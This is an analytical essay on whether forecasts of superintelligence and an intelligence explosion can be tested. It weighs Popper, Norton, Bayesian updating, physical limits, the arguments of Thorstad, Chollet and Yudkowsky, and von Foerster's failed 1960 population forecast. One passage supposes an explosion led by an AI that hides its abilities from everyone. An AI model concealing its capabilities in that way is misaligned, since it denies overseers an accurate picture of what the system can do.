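People who know Popper's work sometimes use it to decide which side deserves the benefit of the doubt. One hypothesis about superintelligence is that it is out of reach, meaning that human technology won't achieve it by 2100 except through extreme luck. Another is that it is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

A sceptic may compare a superintelligent machine to a black swan. Finding a swan of another colour refutes the claim that all swans are white, just as building a superintelligent machine would refute the claim that it is out of reach. Until somebody builds one, the sceptic says, everyone should assume that nobody can. On this view, arguments that engineers might manage it, perhaps by scanning a brain and running a copy on faster hardware, show only that it is logically possible, and mentioning one potential complication is enough to dismiss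 them.

A believer can use the same trick in reverse, by arguing that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, such as a proof that no method of finding a design works better than blind search through a vast number of possibilities. Since nobody has found one, the believer concludes that everyone should assume superintelligence is within reach.

Both arguments mistakenly treat knowing what would refute a hypothesis as evidence about whether it is true. The 2100 deadline also makes these hypotheses more alike than the swan comparison suggests, because both can be refuted. A superintelligence in 2060 would refute "out of reach", and its absence in 2100, after decades of unhampered progress, would refute "within reach". The first could be refuted on any day and the second only at the end, but that difference isn't evidence for either.

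Some sceptics compare the worry about superintelligence to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the world. People could dismiss that fear without absolute proof because physicists had published detailed arguments that the probability was tiny. Anyone who gives superintelligence a tiny probability needs similar arguments.

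### How sceptics avoid refutation

The claim that superintelligence is out of reach is easy to refute in principle, but a sceptic can protect it by changing what counts as intelligence each time a machine passes a test.

Floridi's later essay *Ultraintelligent Machines* makes claims about AI that are hard to refute. It discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to grow smarter by talking to people but soon repeated the abuse they sent it. The essay compares Tay to a paper towel that absorbs whatever it touches, and calls this "the state of AI today and for any realistically foreseeable future". Referring to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, it adds that "machines keep being just machines". No achievement could refute that statement, because a machine is still a machine whatever it achieves. The earlier claim sets no end date for the "realistically foreseeable future", so it is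 as hard to refute as "AI will at some time exceed the best humans".

A sceptic may still be right to decide, after a machine passes a test, that the test is weaker evidence of general intelligence than they had thought. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, it was reasonable to conclude that chess requires less general intelligence than many people had thought, since the program could do nothing else. This reasoning becomes suspicious if the sceptic repeats it after every test and never says which future test would count as evidence.

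A sceptic can make a claim easier to test in the same way as a believer who keeps postponing the date, by committing to a test in advance. For example, a sceptic who thinks that designing useful evaluations is beyond current methods could predict that METR will still find none of the models' designs useful at the end of 2028, and say how much less confident they would be if the prediction were wrong. Saying only that AI lacks "real understanding" makes no testable prediction.

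### One theory or two?

Some defenders of the case for superintelligence reply that critics misuse the word "falsifiable". In their view, a theory is falsifiable only relative to another theory that makes different predictions. If two theories make the same predictions, observation can't favour either, and each is as unfalsifiable as the other. A critic therefore can't argue that their own theory is true because the other is unfalsifiable.

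Suppose three people are watching a small fire in a room with a dog. Ann thinks the fire will go out. Ben thinks it will grow and kill the dog. Carol thinks it will grow but the dog will somehow survive. If the fire grows, Ann's prediction has failed. Ben and Carol both expected this, so it gives no reason to prefer either of their theories. Carol can't fairly call Ben's theory unfalsifiable just because nothing has tested it yet, since nothing has tested hers against his either.

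In the debate about AI, Ann resembles people who thought machines with broad abilities would not arrive in their lifetimes. Ben expects such machines to be catastrophic, and Carol expects them to be safe. Progress since 2020 is much harder to reconcile with Ann's view than with Carol's. This is another reason to separate claims about power from claims about danger, since the same evidence can test the first without testing the second.

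Critics answer that a claim can be unfalsifiable even when its denial is falsifiable, as Popper showed with the example of a perpetual motion machine. No number of days without Jesus's return would refute "Jesus will come again", but his return tomorrow would refute the claim that he won't. Defenders reply that each day without his return is still very slight evidence against it.

The two sides use different concepts. Popper's concept is about whether a possible observation would contradict a statement, so it applies to one statement at a time. The critics are right that, by this standard, a statement can be falsifiable when its denial is not. The defenders use likelihood ratios, which always compare two hypotheses. An observation that doubles the odds of a claim halves the odds of its denial, so evidence about one is always evidence about the other. The second concept is more useful for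 deciding how much to believe a claim. Strict contradiction is rare even in physics, since a theory that gives every possible observation some tiny probability contradicts none of them.

Arguments about AI suggest that the rival theories often agree about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. They found more than 7,500 pairs in which an optimistic conclusion about existential risk contradicted a pessimistic one. On average, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements in a pair were over causes or forecasts. Only 19% were over facts, although factual statements made up 39% of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about whether superintelligence will emerge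 gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and other language models might sort the premises differently. Still, the pattern fits the story of the fire. When people agree about the facts but disagree about what comes next, more facts of the same kind won't do much to settle the argument. Later events could, because predictions about speed can be checked against what happens.

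### Predicting the end but not the path

Defenders sometimes say that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 better than the weather two months from now. Critics reply that a climate forecast for 2100 also implies forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then. They conclude that someone confident about superintelligence should be able to predict something distinctive about the years before it.

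Someone who can't predict the path of a process usually shouldn't be sure of its endpoint, but there are exceptions. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying in any given minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 0.5^60, or about one in a billion billion, so it is practically certain to decay within the hour. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the half-life on vast numbers of other atoms. Nobody has observed a series of civilisations developing AI, so a forecaster who is sure of the endpoint but can't predict the path needs to show what other evidence justifies that confidence.

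Claim 1, that superintelligence is physically possible, has strong support even though no observation could refute it. Leonardo da Vinci had good grounds to think that people could one day fly, because birds do. His reasoning gave no date or workable design, and early designers who copied flapping wings were wrong about the method. Human brains give similar grounds for expecting thinking machines, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the physical limit of intelligence. This reasoning does little to support claims 2 to 5.

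### Untestable truths and testable nonsense

A claim can be true even if no one can test it. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried distant galaxies out of view, and astronomers of that time would see one galaxy surrounded by darkness. If one of them suggested that there were billions of others, she would be right, but her colleagues would have no way to test the claim and good reason to think it fanciful.

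Sometimes a claim seems untestable only because no one has thought of the right experiment. People who had spent their lives in an underground bunker would see objects fall but would never see two of them attract each other, so Newton's law of gravity might strike them as an odd theory with no consequences. Yet they could test it with heavy lead balls and a delicate balance, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s.

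A claim can come true even if it was never falsifiable. If someone had said in 2007 that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, no failed attempt could have refuted the claim. Williams recounts that AI systems contributed to a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in 2026.

The philosopher of science Norton (2025) argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that Popper's criterion has always been the wrong one. In Norton's view, good science differs from bad in how strongly evidence supports it, which is a matter of degree. The theory of atoms was unfalsifiable for most of its history because its supporters held that atoms were far too small to detect. Norton thinks this was a real weakness, but that it would have been clumsy to class atoms with the spirits of nineteenth-century seances.

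He also describes worthless theories that are falsifiable. Flat-earth maps from the nineteenth century put the North Pole at the centre of a disc, with a wall of ice around the rim. On such a map, the southern tips of Africa and South America are much farther apart than on a globe, so any sailor could check. Dowsers, who say that they can find underground water with a stick, make predictions precise enough that a German ministry funded a test of 500 dowsers in 1986. The evidence against both theories is overwhelming. By the same reasoning, a forecaster of superintelligence deserves little credit just for naming a date, since even the prediction that it will arrive next Tuesday is falsifiable.

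Falsifiability can't measure credibility. Norton draws on the logician Carl Hempel, who noticed that a falsifiable statement can imply an unfalsifiable one. For example, "there will be an intelligence explosion by 2035" is falsifiable, but it implies "there will be an intelligence explosion at some time", which isn't. Whenever the dated statement is true, the undated one is too, so the undated one is at least as probable. Removing the date therefore makes the claim harder to refute and, if anything, more likely to be true. It also makes the claim less informative, because a government that hears only "at some time" does not know whether to act this year or leave the matter to later generations.

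Norton does think unfalsifiability can be a useful symptom. It may show that a proposal has no connection with experience, as when cosmologists imagine parallel universes that never affect ours. It may also show that supporters are explaining away existing evidence against a proposal. In 1911, for instance, a physicist who could find no physical mechanism for dowsing suggested that dowsers were clairvoyant.

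Only some versions of the case for superintelligence have these symptoms. An intelligence explosion that gives no warning, led by an AI that hides its abilities from everyone, resembles the parallel universes because the world would look exactly as it does now until it was too late. An explosion that follows from a measured rise in AI's contribution to research can be checked against plenty of observations. Norton's advice on string theory, an untested theory of fundamental physics, is to stop arguing about whether it is falsifiable and ask what the evidence for it is. The same advice applies to both versions of the explosion.

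### How a claim loses credibility without being wrong

Evidence can make a claim less probable without refuting it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone gives "there will be an intelligence explosion by 2035" a probability of 30%. Call a year quiet if AI progress does not accelerate in it. She thinks any given year has a 70% chance of being quiet if the claim is true, since an explosion might start late, and a 95% chance if it is false.

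After one quiet year, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.95, or about 0.74. Her odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.74 gives 0.32, a probability of 24%. If she treats the years as independent, she multiplies by the same ratio for each further quiet year.

| Quiet years so far | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 9% |

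None of those years contradicts the claim, which could still come true in 2034. But she has lost more than two-thirds of her confidence in it.

Treating the years as independent is a simplification that can make her probability too low or too high. If a single chip shortage caused all five quiet years, they are closer to one observation than five, and her probability should stay nearer to 24%. But the deadline should make later quiet years count for more. If the claim is true, the nine years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035 can't all be quiet. Her figures still give that a 4% chance (0.7^9), so they lower her probability too little in the later years.

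A year of accelerating progress has a probability of 30% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Such a year would raise her confidence from 30% to 72%, a gain of 42 percentage points, while a quiet year would lower it by only 6. But she gives the next year an 87.5% chance of being quiet and a 12.5% chance of accelerating, so the expected loss and the expected gain are both 5.25 points. The two are equal whatever the figures, because if she could predict that next year's evidence would raise her confidence on average, she should have raised it already.

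If a result would raise the probability of a claim, the absence of that result must lower it, even if only slightly. Many arguments about AI violate this principle. A believer may treat faster progress as strong support for an intelligence explosion but dismiss slow progress as irrelevant, and a sceptic may treat each disappointing model as proof of a dead end but dismiss each impressive one as hype.

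Suppose that a second person also starts at 30% but believes in a threshold that gives no warning. He gives a quiet year a 95% chance whether or not the claim is true, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and five quiet years leave him at 30%. That may be reasonable, and the quiet years have not made it less so. But he also gives an accelerating year a 5% chance either way, so that would leave him at 30% too. If METR reports that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, he can't cite the report as support for his claim, and his 30% has to rest entirely on the arguments he had before he started watching.

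## Can theory rule it out where observation cannot?

Someone who still believes in an intelligence explosion after years without one might be persuaded by a theoretical argument to give up that belief. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines without inspecting each one because a physical law forbids them all. A comparable law about intelligence could refute even claims that no observation can contradict.

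### Physical limits and the word "arbitrarily"

Physical law does rule out the boldest version of the claim, that AI could become arbitrarily powerful. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates the maximum speed physics allows a computer. Each logical operation moves the machine from one distinguishable state to another. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change, and the minimum shrinks as the machine's energy grows. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^−34 joule seconds. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, its limit would be about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. A heavier machine could do more, but only a finite amount of matter is within reach.

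This limit is far too high to rule out superintelligence. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about the computing power needed to match the human brain. He thought 10^15 arithmetic operations per second were probably enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. Lloyd's limit is 10^29 times the higher figure. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers the limit by a factor of up to a billion, which still leaves it at least 10^20 times the higher figure. An arithmetic operation takes many logical ones, but allowing for that narrows the gap by only a few more powers of ten.

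Engineers will meet other limits much sooner. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Conventional chips could therefore do at most about 3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13, which left room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. The note estimates that software could improve about a trillionfold, but this is much less certain because it depends on guesses about how efficiently brains learn and how far an engineer could improve on them.

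Serious proponents lose little by dropping the word "arbitrarily" from their claim. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that AI progress may keep accelerating past the human level, but warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing.

### Does intelligence itself have a ceiling?

Even a computer with unlimited speed might reach a limit on its intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, illustrates this with a world that contains only noughts and crosses, where people can learn a perfect strategy that no amount of extra computing can beat. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it.

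Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is an agent's average performance over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it. Because the scale has a maximum, an intelligence explosion seems impossible at first sight.

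The result depends partly on the choice of scale. If *I* is the original score, someone could report 1/(1 − *I*) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, so progress that seemed to level off near a ceiling now appears explosive. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but adds that a tiny advantage might decide a contest between near-perfect agents, as a split second decides a race.

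An upper limit on intelligence would rule out superintelligence only if humans were already close to it, and the mathematics doesn't show how close they are. Hutter doubts that people are near the best possible at achieving their goals, though he can't exclude it. He sees no good reason why humans should be near the limit even of what biology could produce.

Hutter also thought that an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. If he was right, there could be no software intelligence explosion, but he gave no estimate of how much algorithms could improve. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, now report that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, after ten years a fixed stock of chips could do work that would have required 59,000 times as many chips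 at the start. This weakens his objection but does not refute it, because researchers made those improvements while their supply of chips was growing.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most careful philosophical argument that growth would stall. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

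1. The hypothesis requires AI's intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond that of the average human.
2. Sustained growth of that kind is so unusual that only strong evidence could make it credible.
3. There are specific reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing behind it.
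4. The leading arguments for sustained growth don't overcome those reasons.
5. We should therefore have little confidence in the hypothesis.

He argues against claim 3, about self-sustaining acceleration, combined with a demanding view of its scale. His argument does not affect claim 1, that superintelligence is physically possible, or a version of claim 2 in which human researchers reach it through steady work.

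For the second premise, Thorstad points to world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

There are also precedents for a sharp acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Two earlier accelerations make a third less extraordinary, though they give no reason to expect it in any particular decade.

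#### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would also face diminishing returns, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

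This premise still looks right in 2026, but it doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the amount of research that machines could do, each would have taken little more than half as long as the last. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper, points out that progress can accelerate even as each step gets harder, if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limited data on AI research favour acceleration once AI does all of the research, though with wide uncertainty.

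#### Intelligence that lags behind computing

Thorstad's best answer to that objection is his premise that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. If doubling the chips makes the machine only slightly more intelligent, it does not double the research. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

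He invited opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and said that nobody had. METR's time horizon, introduced the following year, is a candidate, since it has been doubling every few months. It doesn't measure intelligence directly, and the horizons that OpenAI and Google see in their own work are much shorter than those on benchmarks, but it is no longer safe to assume that no such measure exists. An AI could also do twice as much research without being twice as intelligent, because a company can run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers.

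#### Bottlenecks and resources

An algorithm can't finish before its slowest part does. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of the work in a process becomes faster and the rest doesn't. However fast the nine-tenths gets, the whole process can run at most ten times as fast as before. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

If part of the work never gets faster, there is a limit to how fast the whole can go, but that limit may be very high. Ten times the present pace would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The limit depends on the share of work that resists automation, and that share is changing. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before,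 the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If the figure were 99%, the limit would be 100 times the present pace.

A shortage of chips for experiments, the bottleneck that Davidson considers, could prevent a software intelligence explosion altogether. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest better software alone could not sustain an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way; small ones may be misleading about large models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones with some success. Training runs also currently take three months or more, although developers can improve a model after its main training instead of starting again.

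Thorstad's evidence about physical resources comes mainly from chips. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, new factories cost billions, and many forecasters expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end this decade if it hasn't already. That matters less for AI than it once did. Genewein and colleagues attribute recent growth to three factors: computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply to just over elevenfold a year. If chips stopped improving, the other two would still give 7.5-fold. But spending can't keep that pace for long, because after ten more years it would be nearly ten thousand times as high. Physical limits will therefore slow growth at some point, but this evidence doesn't show that the slowdown will come before superintelligence.

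#### The arguments that Thorstad rejects

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person in design ability, helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that growth would continue through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also treats intelligence and design skill as interchangeable, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

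In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each further improvement takes. He expects effort to be high and recalcitrance low. Thorstad accepts that an AI could improve in several of the ways Bostrom describes, such as by reading the whole Library of Congress, but objects that humanity as a whole already has that library and hasn't become superintelligent. He argues that other scenarios, such as a single clever insight that completes the work, simply assume the rapid improvement they are meant to support.

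Bostrom also supposes that AI's capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean improvement gets easier as machines get better. The history of chips contradicts constant effort, because the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold.

Thorstad is right that both arguments fail, but their failure is a weaker case for scepticism in 2026 than it was when he wrote. Chan and colleagues use data on AI research itself instead of relying on Turing or Moore's law, and a sceptic now has to address that data. Thorstad's paper remains a good reason to reject confident predictions of an explosion within days. It gives less reason to reject the possibility of several years of progress at a few times the present speed, which could take AI past the best humans.

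### Benthall on what better software cannot do

Bostrom mostly treats intelligence as one quantity. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks instead at one task that any capable agent must perform, which is prediction. If an AI can't improve its predictions by rewriting its own software, he argues, it can't explode by that means. He finds four things that determine how well an ideal reasoner predicts:

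- **Accuracy of calculation.** Once the system calculates perfectly, there is nothing left to gain.
- **Speed of calculation.** Better software helps until it reaches the limit of the hardware.
- **Starting assumptions.** These are whatever the system believes before it sees any data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them.
- **Data.** More informative data always helps, but the system must get it from the world.

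He concludes that an AI would need faster hardware and better data, which rewriting its own code can't supply. He admits that the argument isn't decisive.

The first two limits are real, but as with Lloyd's, nobody has shown that current systems are near them. The third is true by definition for an ideal reasoner but misleading about real ones. When engineers find that one neural network design learns faster than another, they have in effect found better starting assumptions by experiment, and an AI that runs experiments could do the same.

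Benthall's most persuasive point was about data, and it now holds only in some fields. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, however, models now generate their own attempts at problems and learn from which ones succeed. That shortcut is not available in biology when the answer depends on a slow experiment with living cells. His argument would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion in a sealed machine with fixed hardware and no way to experiment. An AI with laboratories and data centres could still improve, but more slowly in fields where evidence is hard to obtain.

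### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded.

Chollet first argues that general intelligence doesn't exist because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems belong to worlds without any patterns, and ours has patterns. If a coin has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a simple rule for learning from frequencies gives a chance of about two-thirds that the next flip will be heads. The rule works in our world, though it would be useless in one where the past had no bearing on the future.

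Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever child raised alone in the jungle would not invent science, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. It takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, so he expects no single AI to build a better one. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, humans couldn't greatly outperform chimpanzees, since the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He argues that humans differ little from one another compared with how much minds could differ. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games, and surpassed what people had learned over centuries.

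Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor model of scientific research, but the example still refutes the general principle that one system can never outdo the accumulated work of civilisation. If developers run millions of AI researchers that share results, the contrast between an individual and a civilisation largely disappears.

The third argument is historical. Chollet says that science, armies and investments all feed back on themselves, yet bottlenecks and opposition keep their progress linear or make it level off. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. This refutes the claim that feedback never produces exponential growth in practice, but it doesn't show that the growth rate will rise, since an economy that grows 3% every year grows exponentially but not explosively.

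Yudkowsky is less convincing about science. He broadly agrees that its recent progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracies, but he offers no evidence that a machine would avoid the problem. Elsewhere in the reply he allows for bottlenecks. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster without getting faster computers, progress might be only fifty times as fast.

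Chollet's title claims that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but his better points support only the claim that it would be slow. Limits in the surrounding world can hold an AI back without keeping it at the human level. Yudkowsky compares inferring a human-level ceiling from such limits to saying that a supernova is harmless because it isn't infinitely hot.

One of Chollet's factual premises also no longer holds. In 2017 he could fairly describe AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". A single general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and suggest experiments. But AI companies in 2026 still work as he expected, with AI contributing to progress as one part of a larger human system.

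### Nobody knows how to build one

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, makes a simpler objection that doesn't depend on a theory of growth. She argues that nobody can say which operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us, because if people knew, they would have built it already. She concludes that predictions of such machines by 2030 are baseless and that there is no rational ground for concern.

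The computer scientist Cal Newport made a related case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026). He writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligence and don't know whether it is possible. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets companies avoid the technical details.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, a colleague of Hattiangadi's, replied in November. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, points out that nothing in her argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows exactly how to build something before it is invented, so her argument would be grounds for dismissing every future invention. Economists would also have no rational basis for forecasting growth from new technology.

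His best example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs. Nobody had built one, so their warning was baseless by Hattiangadi's standard.

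Häggström's reply refutes the argument as a general principle. It doesn't show that superintelligence is coming, since nobody knows how to build a perpetual motion machine either, and that is impossible. The 1939 letter deserved attention because chemists had recently split uranium and physicists had a mechanism to discuss. The case for superintelligence needs similar support, and Häggström recommends Chan and colleagues as a better source of it.

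Hattiangadi is right that nobody has a design, but AI developers no longer need to specify the operations their systems perform. Carlsmith notes that training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo Zero built a system that learned to play Go at a level they didn't know how to reach.

Newport's version is stronger where it is more specific. He says that many key innovations are missing and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, superintelligence could arrive well after the dates people now give under claim 2. But his claim is a forecast about technology that later models can prove wrong, and it doesn't rule out superintelligence in principle.

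### How much confidence an argument can give

None of these arguments rules out superintelligence, but someone who finds one of them compelling may still want to call the probability negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that is usually a mistake. An argument gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument is sound, and it may not be. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

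P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument has a flaw.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a sceptic has an argument that the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2040 is 0.1%. She is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and without it she would put the probability at 20%. Her overall estimate should be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.1%, which is twenty-one times the argument's figure. If the argument put the probability at one in a billion instead, and she trusted it equally, her estimate would only fall to about 2%.

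The formula also limits how confident believers can be. If an argument implies that the explosion is 99.9% certain, then with the same 90% trust in the argument and the same 20% probability if it is unsound, the overall probability is only about 92%. The chance of no explosion is therefore about one in twelve rather than one in a thousand.

Ord and colleagues give reasons to take hidden flaws seriously even in the hard sciences. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored a reaction in one form of lithium. The safety case for an American particle collider, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year, contained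 a gap that went unnoticed for five years. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark's correction lowered the estimate, but nobody could have known in advance that it would.

Some arguments about superintelligence are much more likely than others to contain such a flaw. Lloyd's limit follows from well-tested physics in a few steps. Thorstad expects AI research to behave like research on drugs and chips, but this could prove wrong, as Kelvin's calculation did, if AI researchers that companies can copy change the pattern.

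Ord and colleagues say that a second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. If the sceptic had two such arguments, each with a 10% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1%, and her estimate could fall to about 0.3%. Thorstad's reasons are not fully independent, because harder ideas, bottlenecks and scarce resources all draw on the history of research by humans. If that history is a poor guide to research by machines, several of them may fail together.

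## How have forecasts fared when they named a date or an event?

Anyone can check a forecast that names a date or an event by waiting to see whether it comes true, without first deciding which theory of intelligence is sound. Some forecasts of superhuman machines are now sixty years old, and the deadlines for several recent ones have already passed, but the clearest failure was a forecast about people.

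### A population that was to become infinite

The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites reached its date on 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's team suggested that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. The curve that fitted best, which they published in *Science*, was

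*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Late in 2026 the bracket reaches zero and *N* becomes infinite. Each doubling takes about half the time that is left, so each is twice as fast as the one before.

The curve fit the estimates well over nearly two thousand years, with a typical difference of about 7%. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960, the statistical error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the population biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

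| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Accounts differ on when the forecast began to fail. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed puts it around 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the late 1970s.

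The forecast's failure was visible in the growth rate more than a decade before it was visible in the total population. By the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the predicted date, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. The real rate peaked at roughly 2%. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) dates the peak to the 1960s, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette) dates it to 1970. By 1980 the rate had fallen to about 1.8%, already below the formula's 2.1%. The actual population had been higher than the formula predicted, so the prediction did not overtake it until the mid-1990s. Forecasts of accelerating AI deserve the same check on the rate of progress, since a high level of ability can hide the fact that progress has stopped speeding up.

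According to Cohen, the forecast failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The feedback between population and growth had fitted the data for two millennia, but something outside the formula broke it within a decade of publication. Claim 3, that superintelligence will come through self-sustaining acceleration, relies on a similar loop, with AI researchers in place of people. The population case is a warning that a good fit to past acceleration is little help in predicting what might interrupt it. It doesn't show whether anything will interrupt the AI loop, where a possible obstacle such as a chip shortage is very different from a preference for small families.

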